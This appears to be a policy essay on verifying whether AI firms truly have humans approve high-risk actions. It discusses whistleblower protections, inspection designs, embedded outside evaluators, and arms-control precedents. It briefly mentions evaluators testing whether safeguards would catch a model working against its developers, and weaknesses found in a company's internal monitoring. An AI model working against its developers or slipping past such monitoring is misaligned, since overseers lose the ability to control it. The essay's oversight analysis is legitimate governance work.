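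An employer might leave someone off the list of visitors or send an impostor. Baker and colleagues suggest looking people up in publications and on social media, and testing whether they know what their job requires. They would also consider paying whistleblowers, but only after someone had independently confirmed the report.

Interviews would be a separate check from whistleblowing, because an interviewee might reveal a violation by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

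They say it is unclear how well either method would work, because a violator could rely on a few loyal people. Their design draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, not on a trial.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes guarantees of asylum, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. It notes that people can help to check loosely defined safety commitments, while technical methods often verify only narrow claims. This matters for human oversight because no sensor can measure whether a reviewer thought about a case. The paper rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, but that rating is about setting one up, not whether frightened engineers would use it.

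*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article X of the treaty protects anyone, including contractors, suppliers and officials, who in good faith gives credible information about an actual or planned violation. It also covers their family members and close associates. Governments would have to offer them asylum and safe travel, and punishing a whistleblower or revealing their identity without permission would itself violate the treaty.

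Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's rules contain no comparable protection. Their draft leaves out financial rewards because governments might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country.

Three other clauses could undermine this protection. The draft lets a researcher's home state supervise her interviews, which would discourage her from saying anything that state wants to hide. The treaty's technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and the draft doesn't explain how this fits with its promise to protect identities. Finally, inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members would be the same two countries, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless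 three-quarters of its council vote against it, although no country has ever requested such an inspection.

### A version for human review

The draft treaty mainly restricts the training of powerful models, which takes large numbers of chips. Firms that promise human review would have to declare different things. Suppose several rival firms promise that a person will approve every high-risk action, and jointly fund an office that none of them controls.

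Each week, every firm would declare how many high-risk actions it completed, how many a person approved, how many hours its reviewers worked and which systems the actions ran on. It would also give the office a cryptographic hash of its decision log, a short code computed from the log's contents. The office could use the hash to detect later edits to the log, but not to check that the entries were true when written.

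Employees would see only the declarations they could check. A reviewer would see how many approvals the firm had recorded under her name, and a staffing agency would see how many reviewers it had supposedly supplied. An engineer who had written an exemption rule would know something was wrong if the firm declared that no such rule existed.

Inspectors could ask a reviewer:

- Did you make these 12 approvals, at these times?
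- How long does a proper review take, and how long do you usually have?
- When did you last reject or change an action?
- Has anyone asked you to approve actions without opening the file?
- Do you know of similar work that never reaches your queue?

The question about the 12 approvals could expose a false log even if nobody intended to report anything. Suppose the firm skips 50 reviews a week and logs them under the names of its five reviewers. Each quarter, the office picks 60 approvals at random and asks each reviewer about 12 of them. On average, three of the 60 will be false. If a reviewer recognises a false one only a fifth of the time, perhaps because she was on holiday that day, the chance of detecting at least one is about 45% in a quarter (1 − 0.99^60) and 91% in a year.

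Reviewers would also forget some approvals they really made. If they wrongly denied 2% of genuine approvals, there would be about one false alarm a quarter, so a denial would justify checking the log but not accusing the firm. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers answer honestly. If a manager has coached all five, the chance of detection could fall to almost nothing.

The question about unopened files asks a reviewer to admit her own part in reviews that were only nominal. She is more likely to answer truthfully if her firm has promised in writing not to discipline her for past approvals she discloses to the office. The EU's whistleblower directive doesn't protect her from discipline for those approvals.

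The visits would not take much time. If all forty people close to the process attended for 20 minutes every quarter, the firm would lose about 53 working hours a year, while the reviews take 200 hours a week. The office could check the guest list against the log, since everyone whose name appears on an approval should attend.

#### From a report to a check

A report should lead to a check that doesn't reveal who made it:

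1. The office asks the insider where in the log to look, and doesn't tell the firm about the report.
2. It adds the firm to its next round of inspections, which always includes some firms chosen at random.
3. Inspectors collect the log and compare it with the hash that the firm deposited at the time.
4. They count the completed actions from another source, such as a bank's payment records, and examine the suspicious cases along with some ordinary ones.
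5. The firm has a chance to explain any missing approvals.
6. The office tells the other firms whether it has confirmed a breach.

With monthly inspection rounds, the firm could skip about 200 more reviews before the inspectors arrived. The delay helps protect the engineer, which probably justifies it for most payments. If the unreviewed actions could cause a disaster, the office would have to move faster and accept a greater risk of exposing her.

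#### Protecting trade secrets

Inspectors can do most of this work without reading the files. They need each action's number and time, the approver's name, and a record of whether that person opened the file. Even staffing levels and the number of actions are commercially sensitive, and competition authorities might object if rivals exchanged them. The office should therefore keep the figures to itself and share only its findings.

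Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree which questions inspectors may ask, so that staff can tell their firm if inspectors start probing for secrets. But a manager who is allowed to ask an employee what the inspectors asked can also ask what the employee told them. It would be safer to ask everyone in the same job the same questions and give the firm the list beforehand.

Employees who report would need legal protection. A private office run by rivals is not a public authority, so whistleblower laws in the EU and California might not cover reports to it. Each firm would have to promise in its employment contracts that staff may talk to the office without being punished. AI company staff asked for a similar channel in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

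### Could outside evaluators receive the reports?

Some people who could do this job already work inside AI companies. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These embedded evaluators can see internal systems and hear from staff about problems that a test of a finished model would miss.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An engineer might reasonably hesitate to report a breach to her employer's business partner.

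The arrangement with METR is more promising. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto their findings. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic staff may share information with the six, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

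The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. Reuters doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those with the lowest level of access need the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule makes Apollo a poor recipient for a confidential report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and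 that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. But asking for a statement about 50 skipped approvals would tell OpenAI that someone had told the assessors about them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of partners, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

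The four firms will examine how models behave, how well OpenAI tests them and whether its safeguards would catch a model working against its developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The tasks it lists don't include checking that people really approve what OpenAI says they approve.

Still, outside evaluators have found problems. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring within three weeks during their October pilot at the company, according to METR. METR has also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, and its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report used interviews with key employees as evidence. None of this work is known to have started with a whistleblower.

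To receive reports safely, evaluators would need permission to talk to any employee without telling the company. Staff would also need a written promise that such contact is allowed, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them say they were dismissed for communicating with evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this.

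METR now works inside two rival companies, so it could in principle hear from staff at both and apply the same standard. But this overlap is one reason Anthropic won't show evaluators its models' architecture, according to Clubic. As long as a company chooses its own evaluators, a rival also has reason to doubt that they would expose a serious breach.

### What arms control cases show

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, argued in a 1993 essay that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should rely partly on "societal verification". Every country would pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. No major arms control treaty has adopted the idea, so the evidence comes from people who acted without such a law.

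| Insider | How long the secret had lasted | How others checked the report |
|---|---|---|
| Mordechai Vanunu, on Israel's nuclear weapons (1986) | About 20 years after Israel is thought to have built its first weapon | A newspaper had weapons experts study his photographs and question him |
| Vladimir Pasechnik, on Soviet biological weapons (1989) | About 16 years after the Soviet Union set up the organisation he worked for | British officials questioned him, and British and American experts visited four sites in 1991 |
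| Ken Alibek, on the same programme (1992) | About 19 years | Officials compared his account with Pasechnik's and with what the visitors had seen |
| "Curveball", on Iraqi biological weapons (from 1999) | There was no such programme to expose | UN inspectors visited a site he had described; searches after the invasion found no mobile laboratories |

#### Vanunu

Vanunu was a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre. American inspectors visited the centre several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. Vanunu worked in that plant and secretly photographed it. According to the *Sunday Times*, which published his account, only about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees could enter the plant.

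His evidence covered areas the inspectors had not reached, but it came very late, and American intelligence had long believed that Israel had the bomb. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret he exposed did not violate it.

#### Pasechnik and Alibek

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then broke it by expanding its weapons programme through an organisation called Biopreparat. By Alibek's account, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people. Many probably knew only their own small part of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the United States couldn't prove otherwise.

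Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He could tell British officials which institutes to look at. The experts who visited in 1991 got evasive answers and found freshly cleaned laboratories, but they left convinced that the programme was real. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted its existence in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik's report.

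Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, helped to deceive those visitors. He later said he had believed that the United States had its own secret programme until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and defected. Experts have questioned some of his later claims, but rivals can learn from this part of his story. An engineer who believes that every competitor secretly skips reviews has little reason to report her own firm, and evidence that the others are keeping their promise might change her mind.

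#### Curveball

The Iraqi engineer Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on about 100 reports but wouldn't let American officials question him properly. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, relied on Curveball's story in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

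Days later, UN inspectors visited a site where he had said trucks drove in and out of a building, and found a wall blocking their supposed route. The invasion went ahead in March. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had lied because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

German officers had met him many times, but that hadn't been enough to test his claims. Visiting the site was a better test because its result didn't depend on whether he seemed honest. A programme for human oversight should likewise treat a report as a reason to examine particular records.

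The case also reveals a problem with asylum, since some people will invent a report to get it. An authority can delay a cash reward until it has confirmed a report, but an insider in danger needs protection immediately. States could reduce the risk of false reports by offering temporary safety at first and not making permanent residence depend on whether the report proves useful.

### Secrecy laws, spies and planted reports

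A firm can release its staff from a confidentiality agreement but not from laws on state secrets. An engineer on a classified project who told foreign inspectors about skipped approvals might be committing a crime. The draft treaty would forbid governments from prosecuting her, but each government would first have to change its law and then obey the new law even when a report embarrassed it. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for revealing details of its nuclear weapons programme, which is a reason to doubt that governments would do this. The reporting programme would therefore be easiest to run for commercial work and hardest for military work, which rival states may worry about most.

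Governments would also fear espionage. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. Limiting inspectors to agreed questions and banning them from copying data would make it harder to steal technology during a visit, but an inspector could still notice which engineers were unhappy or short of money and pass their names to a spy agency. Rivals could reduce this risk by choosing inspectors from countries without a leading AI company and rotating them often, but they couldn't eliminate it. Competing firms in one country face the milder risk that an inspector might help a competitor recruit their best engineers.

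A rival could plant a false report to waste a competitor's time or damage its reputation. The harm is limited because firms already expect some random inspections and the office announces nothing until it has confirmed a breach. The office could also exclude anyone who knowingly lied to it. A cheating firm might plant false reports about itself, hoping that inspectors would grow tired of finding nothing. The office could guard against this by judging each report on details it can check, not on how many earlier reports about that firm were wrong.

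Small, carefully chosen teams are the hardest problem. Dimona's underground plant stayed secret for about two decades with a staff of 150, and hiding 50 skipped reviews would take far fewer people. If the firm skips the reviews inside its declared system, inspectors can still learn from reviewers who don't know about the scheme, because they won't remember giving the approvals recorded under their names. But if three loyal employees run the 50 actions on an undeclared system, the other 37 people who visit the office may have nothing to report. The office would then depend on computing bills and payment records, or on one of the three changing sides as Alibek did.
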